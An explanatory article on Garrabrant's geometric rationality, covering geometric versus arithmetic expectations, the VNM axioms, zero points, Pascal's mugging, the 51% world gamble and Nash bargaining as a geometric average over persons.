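# Geometric rationality: maximizing geometric instead of arithmetic expectations

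## Background: expected utility, two kinds of average, and Garrabrant's proposal

Geometric rationality is a family of methods for making decisions under uncertainty that multiply quantities where the standard theory adds them. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant introduced the name in *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a series of eight posts on the forum LessWrong. Under the standard theory, an agent who faces equal chances of two results judges the prospect by their average. A geometrically rational agent instead uses the square root of their product, which is lower whenever the two results differ. Garrabrant argued that several well-known procedures in economics, gambling and statistics already work this way, and that people may reasonably follow them even where they conflict with the standard theory.

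### Expected utility

The usual account is expected utility theory, "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality" according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). (Instrumental rationality is rationality in choosing means to whatever ends one has.) The theory compares lotteries. A lottery, in this technical sense, is any option that yields each of several outcomes with a definite probability, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. If a lottery L yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, and u(O) is the number that measures how desirable the agent finds an outcome, then the expected utility of L is

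EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

and the theory recommends the lottery for which this sum is largest.

A ranking of outcomes does not determine the numbers used in the sum. Suppose one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4, another pair has 0 and 5, and these numbers represent only the agent's order of preference. At even chances, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. But any number above 4 would represent the best outcome's rank equally well. Replacing 5 with 10 raises the second pair's average to 5, which reverses the comparison even though the agent's preferences have not changed.

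Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got round this by asking about gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose we offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chances until it seems exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, setting the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 gives Bangkok a utility of 1/4·0 + 3/4·1 = 3/4.

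All this takes for granted that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what preferences must be like for that to be so. Their conditions, the VNM axioms, are these:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
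- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two options never changes which of them the agent prefers.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if the agent behaves as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything, or to have feelings that the utilities measure.

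Continuity implies that a small enough chance of death is worth accepting for a gain of $10. Some people find this too strong, though they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Garrabrant gives up a different axiom, independence. Under independence, if the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, then a ticket that gives Bangkok on heads and Cardiff on tails should beat a ticket that gives Amsterdam on heads and Cardiff on tails, since the tickets differ only on heads. In the formula, Cardiff adds the same term to both sums, so it cancels in the comparison.

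Preferences that satisfy the axioms determine the utility function except for its zero point and the size of its unit. The traveller's utilities could instead be 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff, where each new number is four times the old one plus 1. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, because every expected utility EU becomes a·EU + b and the lotteries stay in the same order.

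The freedom is harmless for a single agent but becomes a problem once there are two. Suppose two travellers both rank the cities as above and are indifferent between Bangkok and the 3/4 lottery. One could go to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok, or the reverse, and their preferences don't determine which arrangement contains more total desirability. One traveller may love Cardiff while the other only finds it the least bad option. Adding up utilities across people therefore requires a common unit, which the VNM axioms do not provide.

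### Two kinds of average

Expected utility is an *arithmetic expectation*: the probability-weighted sum of a quantity's possible values. The *geometric expectation* is the product of the possible values, each raised to the power of its probability. Where f(x) is the value that the quantity takes in case x, and P(x) is the probability of that case,

E[f] = the sum, over all cases x, of P(x)·f(x)

G[f] = the product, over all cases x, of f(x)^P(x)

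If a quantity is equally likely to be 4 or 9, its arithmetic expectation is 1/2·4 + 1/2·9 = 6.5. Its geometric expectation is 4^(1/2) · 9^(1/2) = 2·3 = 6, the ordinary geometric mean of the two numbers. If 9 is instead three times as likely as 4, the arithmetic expectation rises to 1/4·4 + 3/4·9 = 7.75, and the geometric expectation rises to 4^(1/4) · 9^(3/4), or about 7.35. A less probable value gets a smaller exponent, so it affects the product less.

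Logarithms turn the product into a sum. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the logarithm of a power brings the exponent down in front, so

ln G[f] = the sum, over all cases x, of P(x)·ln f(x)

which is the arithmetic expectation of the logarithm of f. A larger number always has a larger logarithm. Whichever option has the highest geometric expectation must therefore also have the highest expected logarithm, and to "geometrically maximize" a quantity, in Garrabrant's phrase, is to make the choice that maximizes its expected logarithm. Four options show the two criteria moving together:

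| Option | Arithmetic expectation | Geometric expectation | Expected logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 9, with 9 three times as likely | 7.75 | 7.35 | 1.994 |
| 4 or 9, equally likely | 6.5 | 6 | 1.792 |
| 6.2 for certain | 6.2 | 6.2 | 1.825 |
| 4 or 9, with 4 three times as likely | 5.25 | 4.90 | 1.589 |

The last two columns rank the options identically, and both place the even gamble below the certain 6.2, whereas the arithmetic column places it above.

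The geometric expectation never exceeds the arithmetic one, and the gap grows as the possible values spread apart. Equal chances of one cent and $100 have an arithmetic expectation of about $50 and a geometric expectation of $1. A reader of Garrabrant's *The Geometric Expectation* (2022), the third post in the series, raised this bet as a puzzle, since anyone who valued such offers at $1 would soon be ruined. Another reader answered that the average should be taken over the whole bank balance, not the amount added to it. For someone with $1,000, the possible balances are $1,000.01 and $1,100, which have a geometric expectation of $1,048.81 and an arithmetic expectation of about $1,050. That person would therefore value the offer at about $49.

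Adding a fixed amount to every possible value never changes an arithmetic ranking, but it can change a geometric one. Multiplying every value by the same positive number changes neither ranking, so a bet with a geometric expectation of $6 has one of 600 cents when measured in cents. The geometric formula has no sensible meaning for negative values, and a single zero with any positive probability makes the whole product zero. This matters for utilities because, unlike money and probabilities, they have no natural zero. On the scale from 0 to 1, the traveller's 3/4 chance of Cardiff has a geometric expectation of 0, because the other prize, Amsterdam, has value 0. On the scale from 1 to 5, the same lottery has a geometric expectation of about 3.34, well above the minimum. Both scales describe the same preferences, so anyone who wants to average utilities geometrically must first specify what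 counts as zero.

### Multiplying or taking logarithms

Even if the two descriptions always select the same option, Garrabrant had several reasons to prefer the geometric expectation. One concerned units. "What even is a log dollar?" Garrabrant asked. For equal chances of $4 and $9, the geometric expectation is $6, which is a sum of money. The expected logarithm is 1.79, which has no clear unit and becomes 6.40 when the same amounts are measured in cents.

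Another reason is simplicity. Nobody defines x times y as the exponential of ln x plus ln y, though the definition would be correct, and Garrabrant thought it just as perverse to define the multiplicative average using logarithms. (For continuous quantities, the same idea gives the geometric integral, which multiplies where the familiar integral adds. Garrabrant considers it one of the most underrated concepts in mathematics.) On this view, people get too little practice thinking multiplicatively. They take logarithms of naturally multiplicative quantities so that they can add them, and then wonder why logarithms turn up in so many seemingly unrelated places. Garrabrant's explanation is that these places are related, and that the underlying operation should turn up often because it is simple, though its usual notation makes it look complicated.

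The argument about units is sound and helps with interpretation, but it changes no decision. "Maximize the expected logarithm of wealth" sounds like a claim that a person enjoys each extra dollar less than the one before, whereas "maximize the geometric expectation of wealth" leaves the dollars as they are and changes how the cases are combined. The argument from simplicity is weaker, since it would support other averages too. One reader asked why there should not also be a "harmonic rationality", built on the harmonic mean, which for equal chances of 4 and 9 is about 5.5. An elegant definition does not answer that question, so the case for multiplying has to come from the particular problems in which it is useful.

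### What the series claims

Garrabrant deliberately defines geometric rationality loosely, as techniques that tend to maximize the geometric expectation of "natural features (of the world or the self)", and names four of them in the series. Nash bargaining makes a choice for several parties by maximizing the product of their gains, which Garrabrant interprets as a geometric expectation taken without knowing which party one is. Kelly betting sizes each bet to geometrically maximize wealth. Thompson sampling chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation* (2022), Garrabrant recast this as geometrically maximizing, across the hypotheses one entertains, the probability of picking the best action. The fourth, which Garrabrant qualifies with "arguably", is Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs on new evidence,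 which results from geometrically maximizing the probability one assigns to the true state of the world.

These methods all multiply, but they multiply different quantities: gains in utility, money, the chance of acting well, and the probability given to the truth. The kind of uncertainty also differs. In bargaining, it is not ordinary uncertainty about the world, since the parties know who they are. A good argument for multiplying in one setting therefore needs further work before it applies to another.

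Garrabrant also hypothesized that evolution inclined people towards geometric rationality, and that the intellectual culture of LessWrong had drawn its readers too far towards the arithmetic kind. As support, Garrabrant pointed to the common dislike of risk, but admitted to not having looked deeply into the data and described some of the arguments as rather weak.

The circumstances of publication explain some of this unevenness. Garrabrant had been holding the posts back to develop a better theoretical grounding for them. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed together with Alameda Research, the trading firm of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. *sadly ftx*, written within weeks of the events, describes a situation that kept getting worse several times a day. When the forum's community wanted orientation after the collapse, Garrabrant published the posts as they were, beginning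 on 21 November and ending a month later. As a result, bargaining and betting come first, although both depend on the geometric expectation, which is defined only in the third post.

In the closing post, Garrabrant conceded that the series is "not a complete framework" and that some of its posts were propaganda that did not draw attention to the flaws. One flaw Garrabrant named is that the series doesn't explain where the zero points come from. Garrabrant described the series as a reaction to a flawed unified theory and "a gesture at a place a theory might grow", rather than a unified theory of its own. In the post that rejects the independence axiom, Garrabrant formally defined a geometrically rational preference but warned that the definition was not good enough and should not be used outside that post. Garrabrant later asked the forum a purely mathematical question about what remains of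 the VNM theorem's structure under weaker versions of independence.

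## Averaging outcomes geometrically and averaging utility functions geometrically

"Maximize the geometric expectation of utility" can mean two things. Someone with a single utility function can average it geometrically over the possible outcomes of a lottery (the outcome rule). Garrabrant's formal definition instead uses several utility functions, calculating the lottery's ordinary, arithmetic expected utility under each and then averaging the results geometrically. The outcome rule is equivalent to expected utility theory with the logarithm of the original utility function, except where some outcome has a utility of zero. Garrabrant's rule can rank a coin flip above both of its prizes, which expected utility theory never does.

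### The outcome rule

Suppose the traveller's utilities are 1 for Amsterdam, 4 for Bangkok and 5 for Cardiff. Under the outcome rule, a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise has the value 5^p · 1^(1−p) = 5^p. This equals Bangkok's 4 when p is about 0.86, not 0.75 as before, so the outcome rule makes the traveller more cautious. But an ordinary expected utility maximizer with utilities of 0, 1.386 and 1.609, the logarithms of 1, 4 and 5, would also require an 86% chance of Cardiff, and would agree with this traveller about every other lottery over these cities.

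The same holds for any positive utilities, because the geometric expectation and the expected logarithm rank options the same way. The outcome rule therefore satisfies independence. Mixing a lottery C, with probability p, into A and B gives the values G[C]^p · G[A]^(1−p) and G[C]^p · G[B]^(1−p), and the common factor G[C]^p doesn't affect which is larger.

StrivingForLegibility (2024) also proved the converse in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*. If an agent satisfies the VNM axioms and has the expected utility function U, then V = e^U describes the same preferences, and the value of each lottery under V is the geometric expectation of V over its outcomes. The proof works for any average made by applying a continuous increasing function f, averaging arithmetically and then applying the inverse of f. Setting f = ln gives the geometric expectation,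 and f(V) = −1/V gives the harmonic one, so "harmonic rationality" would also be VNM rationality in a different notation.

Some readers of the LessWrong post *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility?* thought that its title made no sense. In the VNM theorem, utility is the function whose arithmetic expectation the agent maximizes, so nobody can measure it that way and then average it differently. The post's answer was that "utility" in the title means how good an outcome is, and that two people can agree about this before they consider any risk. If Alice and Bob assign the same goodness to every outcome, but Alice averages arithmetically and Bob geometrically, it seems odd to say that Bob has different values. One critic replied that before writing down goodness values for a robot that will act on their behalf, they would want to know how the robot will average them, and would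 write different numbers depending on the answer.

The critic is right that either average can produce the same behaviour as long as utilities are positive. But Bob's position is still distinct when the numbers measure something with its own scale, such as lives. Bob can hold that saving two thousand people is exactly twice as good as saving one thousand and still be cautious about gambles. Calling this a logarithmic utility function would imply that Bob thinks each additional life saved matters less.

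### What happens at zero

Zero has no logarithm, so the translation fails for outcomes with value 0. The geometric formula still gives an answer, but any chance of such an outcome makes the whole product 0. Harwood, in *Geometric Averaging in Consequentialist Ethics*, points out that a 1% risk of extinction with a 99% chance of doubling the population is then rated the same as a 99% risk with a 1% chance. Continuity also fails. If X is extinction, Y is something better and Z is better still, no mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y, because every mixture with some chance of X has the value 0. With zeros allowed, the unmodified formula also violates independence, since adding the same risk of extinction to two unequal options makes them equal.

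Harwood's repair is to replace zero with a tiny quantity ε and see which option wins as ε shrinks. Suppose one option brings extinction with probability p and otherwise multiplies the population by a, while another has probability q and multiplier b. The ratio of their geometric expectations is

a^(1−p) · ε^p / (b^(1−q) · ε^q)

As ε approaches zero, the option with the smaller risk of extinction wins, and the multipliers a and b matter only if the risks are equal. This restores independence but not continuity, and the results are extreme. A follower of the repaired rule would accept a certain loss of 99.9% of the population over a 10^(−100,000) chance of extinction with unlimited growth otherwise.

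Is that irrational? The post worries that such an agent ends up worse off with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. A commenter objected that this is not a money pump in the proper sense, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off for certain. The practical difficulty seems more serious to me than either point if we put it in terms of ordinary decisions: 

someone who gives every event some probability, as careful Bayesians do, will find a risk of zero in every option. Two real options almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the smallest difference in that risk would settle nearly every choice, and the geometric expectation would hardly ever come into play.

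When an outcome is zero, then, "a different average" does describe something that no utility function with finite values can reproduce. A critic could assign that outcome a utility of minus infinity, but that needs the same repair. The repaired rule gives absolute priority to avoiding one kind of outcome, and then maximizes ordinary expected utility with a logarithmic utility function.

### Garrabrant's rule

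In Garrabrant's definition, a preference between lotteries is geometrically rational if there is some probability distribution P over utility functions, each with values in a fixed interval (say from 0 to 1), such that the agent ranks every lottery L by

G over U drawn from P of ( E over O drawn from L of U(O) )

The inner expectation is over the lottery's outcomes O, and the outer one is over the utility functions U. P can represent the weights given to several people, or to subagents (parts of one agent with their own interests), rather than uncertainty.

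Suppose two utility functions have equal weight. One gives outcome A the value 0.9 and outcome B the value 0.1, and the other reverses these values. If A is certain, the two expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and their geometric mean is 0.3. The geometric mean is also 0.3 if B is certain. A fair coin flip between A and B has an expected utility of 0.5 under both functions, so the geometric mean is 0.5.

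| Average over outcomes | Average over utility functions | A for certain | B for certain | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Geometric | Geometric | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Arithmetic | Geometric | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

No single utility function can reproduce the last row. The function's expected value for the coin flip would be halfway between its values for A and B, so it could not exceed both. Its geometric average could not exceed both either, since a geometric mean also lies between the numbers averaged.

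The middle row shows why it matters to mix the two kinds of average. StrivingForLegibility proved that two nested averages of the same kind reduce to a single average over pairs of a utility function and an outcome, and the result is again VNM-rational. A strict preference for randomizing requires one arithmetic average and one geometric average.

VNM agents with bounded utilities are the special case in which P puts all its weight on one function, because the geometric mean of a single number is that number. The rule also gives a VNM agent if all the functions are positive multiples of one another. Outside such cases it can violate independence. With finitely many utility functions it always satisfies continuity, even at zero, because a lottery's value changes without jumps as its probabilities change. The outcome rule satisfies independence but can violate continuity, so an argument against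 one of these axioms supports at most one of the two rules. Garrabrant accepted that the definition fits Nash bargaining better than Kelly betting, which an expected utility maximizer with logarithmic utility in wealth would practise anyway.

### Pascal's mugging

Most of the ethical arguments concern the outcome rule. "Pascal's mugging" is the name for an offer with a tiny chance of an enormous gain and a near-certain small loss. Let the current utility be u₀, the chance of winning p, the gain Δ and the loss δ. An arithmetic maximizer accepts when Δ is greater than δ·(1−p)/p. A follower of the outcome rule accepts when (u₀+Δ)^p · (u₀−δ)^(1−p) is greater than u₀, which rearranges to

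Δ > u₀ · (u₀/(u₀−δ))^((1−p)/p) − u₀

With a starting utility of 100, the two conditions require gains of these sizes:

| Chance of winning | Loss otherwise | Gain needed, arithmetic | Gain needed, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 990 | about 3.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9,990 | about 5 × 10^47 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 99.9 | about 172 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 9,900 | no gain is enough |

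The required gain grows exponentially as the chance shrinks, so the mugger has to promise far more. But if utility has no upper limit, some promise will still work. The third row also shows that there is almost no protection against a mugger who asks for very little.

The usual defence against the mugger is a bounded utility function, which limits how much utility anyone can promise. Harwood answers that a bound does not remove the problem for someone whose utility is now far below it, since that person will still accept some near-certain losses for a tiny chance of a large gain. A logarithmic utility function gives exactly the same protection as geometric averaging in every row of the table except the last, where the mugger demands everything and geometric averaging gives more protection.

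### A 51 percent gamble with the world

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, provided that the two Earths would not interact. The arithmetic expectation is 1.02 Earths, compared with one for not playing. After ten rounds of double or nothing, the expectation is 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything still exists is about 0.12%.

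The geometric expectation of a single round is 2^0.51 · 0^0.49 = 0, so a follower of the outcome rule declines. Many people would agree, but fewer would also decline at a 99.999% chance of winning, where the geometric expectation is still zero. If losing instead left 1% of the world's value, a follower of the rule would play when the chance of winning exceeded about 87%, so the refusal at any odds short of certainty depends on losing leaving nothing. The refusal at 51% does not depend on this. Maximizing expected logarithmic utility gives the same 87% threshold, and many other utility functions that level off would also lead someone to decline at 51%.

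### Facts about people whom the choice does not affect

*Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility?* stipulates for this gamble that there is no other life in the universe, and the result depends on that stipulation. If a hundred other Earths exist and are safe, the choice is between 101 Earths for certain and a gamble on 102 or 100. The gamble then has a slightly higher geometric expectation, even though the stakes are the same.

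Harwood gives an example that doesn't involve extinction. A starship captain can save 40,000 of 500,000 endangered passengers for certain, or take a 10% chance of saving them all and a 90% chance of saving none. Another 500,000 people in the fleet are safe. A second fleet of a million people, light years away, may or may not have survived.

| Geometric expectation of survivors | Save 40,000 | Take the chance |
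|---|---|---|
| Second fleet lost | 540,000 | about 536,000 |
| Second fleet intact | 1,540,000 | about 1,544,000 |

The captain's choice therefore depends on people it cannot affect. An arithmetic maximizer takes the chance either way. The philosopher Derek Parfit had made a similar complaint about average utilitarianism, under which whether to have a child could depend on the welfare of the ancient Egyptians. Under the outcome rule, decisions about Earth could depend on research on distant aliens.

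Harwood replies that background facts should sometimes matter. A conservationist may reasonably take more risks with a colony of parrots after learning of another large colony elsewhere, and the death of a hundred people seems worse if they are the last hundred. Harwood adds that background facts also affect the choices of any expected utility maximizer with a nonlinear utility function. This is nearly right, so the objection doesn't apply only to geometric averaging. Exponential functions are an exception, because adding a constant to every outcome only rescales them. The parrot example also seems to concern the value of a species' survival, which an ordinary utility function can include directly.

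The outcome rule loses its caution when a large fixed background is added to the outcomes. The logarithm is almost a straight line over small proportional changes, so the two averages nearly agree. In *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant considers donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. If the movement already has plenty of money, each donor's contribution is proportionally small, and each should maximize it arithmetically. Garrabrant replies that the donors make correlated decisions, so their combined effect is not small, but concedes that this reply fails where outcomes are largely independent. A second reply is that caring about a *total* across possible worlds already assumes addition, and one might care geometrically instead. The dispute is then about what to value rather than which average to use.

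### Negative utilities

Some outcomes seem worse than nothing, so their utilities should be negative. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Should We Maximize the Geometric Expectation* gave the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of −5, a 30% chance of 3 and a 20% chance of −2. Its geometric expectation is a complex number, and complex numbers have no order from worse to better.

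One reply in the same discussion is to put bad outcomes between 0 and 1, where they lower a product just as negative numbers lower a sum. The obvious way to do this is to replace each utility u with e^u. The lottery then has a geometric expectation of e^(−2), where −2 is the arithmetic expectation of the original utilities. This gives exactly the same ranking as arithmetic averaging, so the proposal changes only the notation. Adding a constant large enough to make every utility positive preserves a difference between the averages, but it brings back the problem of where to put the zero. One commenter on the LessWrong version concluded that geometric averaging suits wealth and arithmetic averaging suits welfare, which has no evident lower limit.

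### Pooling independent gambles

Suppose a coin flip multiplies a person's utility by either 1.5 or 0.6. The arithmetic expectation is 1.05 times the starting amount, and the geometric expectation is about 0.949 times. The geometric figure is also the long-run growth factor per flip for one person who keeps repeating the bet. If a large population takes the bet once, each person with a separate coin, and shares the results equally, everyone ends up with about 1.05 times the starting amount. If each person had instead maximized the geometric expectation of their own flip, they would all have refused the bet and been worse off.

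Harwood answers that sharing changes the gamble. The mistake in the objection is averaging the coin's payoffs instead of what each person receives. With sharing, each person receives a near-certain 1.05, whose geometric expectation is also about 1.05. Even partial sharing is enough. If winners give half their gains to losers, the multipliers become 1.25 and 0.85, with a geometric expectation of 1.03. Full sharing gives 0.998 between two people and 1.016 among three, so three cautious people who trust one another should accept. A person with logarithmic utility would reason the same way.

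Sharing cannot help when a single chance event decides whether everyone lives or dies. Imagine that only a thousand people are left, and they can choose between a 51% chance that all survive, with no survivors otherwise, and the certain survival of 500, selected at random. The first option gives each person a better chance of surviving, so each would vote for it. The geometric expectation of survivors is 0 for the first option and 500 for the second. According to the post, the second option is not obviously wrong, since it guarantees that humanity continues. An ordinary utility function could express the same concern. For example, the expected logarithm of one plus the number of survivors is also higher for the certain 500, but this function does not automatically rule out an option that might leave no survivors.

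## Nash bargaining as a geometric average over persons

Garrabrant's rule averages several utility functions geometrically. When each function belongs to a different person, the rule becomes the bargaining method that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for two people who can both gain from a deal. Nash meant it to describe what rational bargainers would agree on, while Garrabrant recommends it for choosing on behalf of people whose utilities have no common unit.

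### Nash's problem and its solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two equally skilled bargainers who know each other's preferences and must both consent to any deal. Each has a utility function with an arbitrary zero and unit, and Nash set both zeros at the outcome without a deal. Each available deal gives a pair of utilities, and these pairs make up the feasible set. The bargainers can agree to choose between two deals by a lottery with any odds, so the set contains the line segment between any two of its points.

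A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one point from every such set. Nash looked for a solution that meets four conditions, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, states in their modern form:

- Pareto optimality: no other feasible deal makes one party better off without making another worse off.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set looks the same after the parties trade places, they receive equal utilities.
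- Scale invariance: measuring someone's utility from a different zero or in a different unit does not change the deal.
- Contraction independence: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the parties still choose it.

Many later writers call the last condition the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It concerns shrinking sets of deals, and is a different condition from the independence axiom for lotteries. Only one solution meets all four. If d₁ and d₂ are the utilities without a deal, the parties choose the feasible point with the largest value of

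(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂)

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter possessions. Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which are worth 8 to Bill and 9 to Jack. Jack hands over a pen, a toy and a knife, which are worth 4 to Jack and 20 to Bill. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, so the sum would rise from 17 to 18 but the product would fall to 56.

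For many parties with unequal bargaining power, the weighted version gives each party i a weight pᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and maximizes the product of the terms (uᵢ − dᵢ)^pᵢ. It meets every condition except symmetry. Anbarci and Sun trace it to 1972 work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten.

### Choosing without knowing who one is

The weighted product is a geometric expectation, provided that the weights are probabilities of something. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, takes them to be the probabilities of being each person, as judged from behind a "veil of ignorance". This is a thought experiment in which someone chooses for a group without knowing which member they are. If P gives the probability of being each person, and each person's utility counts from that person's zero point, the choice maximizes

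G over i drawn from P of ( E[uᵢ] )

The inner expectation, which also covers any randomness in the choice itself, stays arithmetic, so each person still evaluates lotteries in the usual way.

A utilitarian behind the same veil would replace G with E and maximize the sum of pᵢ·sᵢ·E[uᵢ], where sᵢ converts person i's utility into a common unit. Multiplying pᵢ and sᵢ into a single weight obscures the difference between the probability of being person i and the conversion of their utility. Garrabrant thinks the probabilities are closer to an empirical matter, though they need not be equal, since some of the people may exist only in possible futures. The conversion factors are harder to find. The geometric version does not require them, because multiplying someone's utility by sᵢ multiplies every option's score by the same number, sᵢ^pᵢ.

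The veil determines the weights but doesn't justify multiplying utilities. Harsanyi used a similar device to defend adding them, and the philosopher John Rawls used one to defend helping the worst-off. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Garrabrant's post, doubted that the veil is neutral. On this view, people are physical systems without built-in utility functions, so assigning them utility functions requires modelling choices, and a person who imagines forgetting their identity still makes those choices in their own way.

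### When the largest sum and the largest minimum coincide

Garrabrant's case for multiplying rests on a theorem about two other rules. One is utilitarian and maximizes the weighted sum of utilities. The other, which Garrabrant calls egalitarian, maximizes the lowest utility that anyone receives. Both need a common unit, and they usually disagree. Suppose that everyone's zero point and probability are known, that the parties can randomize, and that some option gives everyone a positive utility. Then there are units in which one outcome has both the largest weighted sum and the largest minimum, and that outcome is the Nash point. The proof has four steps:

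1. Start with arbitrary units and find the option that maximizes the expected logarithm, the sum of pᵢ·ln uᵢ. Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, two options with different utilities cannot tie for first place, since a mixture of them would score higher. Let nᵢ be person i's utility at this Nash point.
2. Divide each person's utility by nᵢ, so that everyone receives 1 at the Nash point. This only subtracts a constant from the expected logarithm. The same option therefore still has the highest score, which is now 0.
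3. Suppose that another option had a weighted sum of 1 + ε, with ε above zero. Choose it with a small probability q, and the Nash point otherwise. If the other option gives person i a utility of vᵢ, the mixture gives 1 + q·(vᵢ − 1), whose logarithm is close to q·(vᵢ − 1). The expected logarithm is then about q·ε, which is above 0 and contradicts step 2. No option can therefore have a weighted sum above 1.
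4. The lowest of several numbers never exceeds their weighted average, so no option has a minimum above 1 either. An option with a minimum of exactly 1 must give everyone exactly 1, since anything more would push the average above 1.

Take two people, A and B, each with probability 1/2. Their best available combinations are u_A = 10 cos t and u_B = sin t, for angles t from 0 to 90 degrees. The product is 10·cos t·sin t = 5·sin 2t, which peaks at 45 degrees. In the original units, the three rules choose very different points:

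| Quantity maximized | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.95 | 0.10 |
| Product | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| Minimum | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Dividing A's utilities by 7.07 and B's by 0.71 gives √2·cos t and √2·sin t. Their average is cos(t − 45°), which reaches its maximum of 1 at 45°. The smaller of the two also reaches its maximum of 1 there. At 30°, the rescaled utilities are 1.22 and 0.71, with an average of 0.97 and a minimum of 0.71.

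The result also holds for unequal probabilities, but at a different point. If the probability of being A is 3/4, the weighted product peaks at 30 degrees, where A gets 8.66 and B gets 0.5. Dividing each person's utility by these values makes the weighted sum equal to cos(t − 30°), and both this sum and the minimum of the two rescaled utilities peak at 30 degrees.

Garrabrant originally claimed more uniqueness than the argument supports, and corrected the post after Caspar Oesterheld asked in the comments for the missing half of the proof. In the corrected version, the Nash point is the only outcome with both the largest weighted sum and equal utilities for everyone. We can choose units in which such an outcome gives everyone a utility of 1. For any other option, the expected logarithm is at most the logarithm of the weighted sum, which is at most ln 1 = 0. The equal outcome has an expected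 logarithm of 0, so it maximizes the expected logarithm and must be the Nash point. Several actions may still produce those utilities.

Without the demand for equality, uniqueness can fail once there are three people. Suppose A can have any utility up to 1, whatever the others get, while B and C can have any utilities whose squares add up to at most 1. With equal probabilities, the Nash point is (1, 0.71, 0.71). Now multiply A's utility by 0.1, B's by 0.6 and C's by 0.8. The sum is then largest at (1, 0.6, 0.8), where the rescaled utilities are 0.1, 0.36 and 0.64. The minimum is also as large as possible, because A can get no more. Almost any division between B and C becomes optimal in both senses under suitable units. This example fails under a stricter rule that maximizes the lowest utility, then the next-lowest. Garrabrant was unsure whether that rule restores uniqueness in general.

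Much of this predates the post. Nash's proof rescales the utilities so that the solution is (1, 1), then shows that no feasible pair sums to more than 2. Nash next encloses the feasible set in a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on the line where utilities sum to 2. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, (1, 1) is the solution for the square, and by contraction independence it is also the solution for the original set. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) counted an outcome as acceptable only if some choice of units makes it both equitable and efficient, in the sense of having the largest total utility. The economist Shiran Rachmilevitch credits Shapley with proving that Nash's solution is the only scale-invariant one that meets this condition. Garrabrant's version also includes the probabilities of being each person.

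### Utility monsters

A utility monster is someone whose utilities cause a rule to give them nearly everything. Garrabrant describes one for each of the two rules, named after *Sesame Street* characters. Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from every cookie, so maximizing the sum of utilities gives him all the cookies. Oscar the Grouch hates everything and gets only a tiny utility even in the best possible world, so maximizing the minimum utility means devoting almost everything to him.

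Suppose we divide 100 cookies between one of these characters and an ordinary person who gets a utility of 1 from each cookie. Maximizing the sum of utilities gives Cookie Monster all 100 if he gets a million units from each cookie. If Oscar gets a millionth of a unit from each, maximizing the minimum gives him all but about a ten-thousandth of one cookie. If the character gets utility c from each cookie and receives x cookies, the product of the two utilities is c·x·(100 − x). This is largest at x = 50 for every positive c, so maximizing the product gives either character half the cookies.

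Maximizing the product protects against changes in the units of utility, but not against changes in the starting point from which gains are measured. If Cookie Monster's gains were measured from 60 cookies instead of none, the product would be largest when Cookie Monster received 80. Any scale-invariant solution resists utility monsters, not just the product.

### Closer to the sum or to the minimum?

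With two parties, the Nash point lies on the frontier between the point with the largest sum and the point with the largest minimum, whatever units we use. In the barter between Bill and Jack, the largest sum is 18, which deals with gains from (18, 0) to (14, 4) all reach. The largest minimum requires a lottery in which Jack gives up the knife with probability 1/8, so that each expects to gain 6.75. Nash's deal, (12, 5), falls in between.

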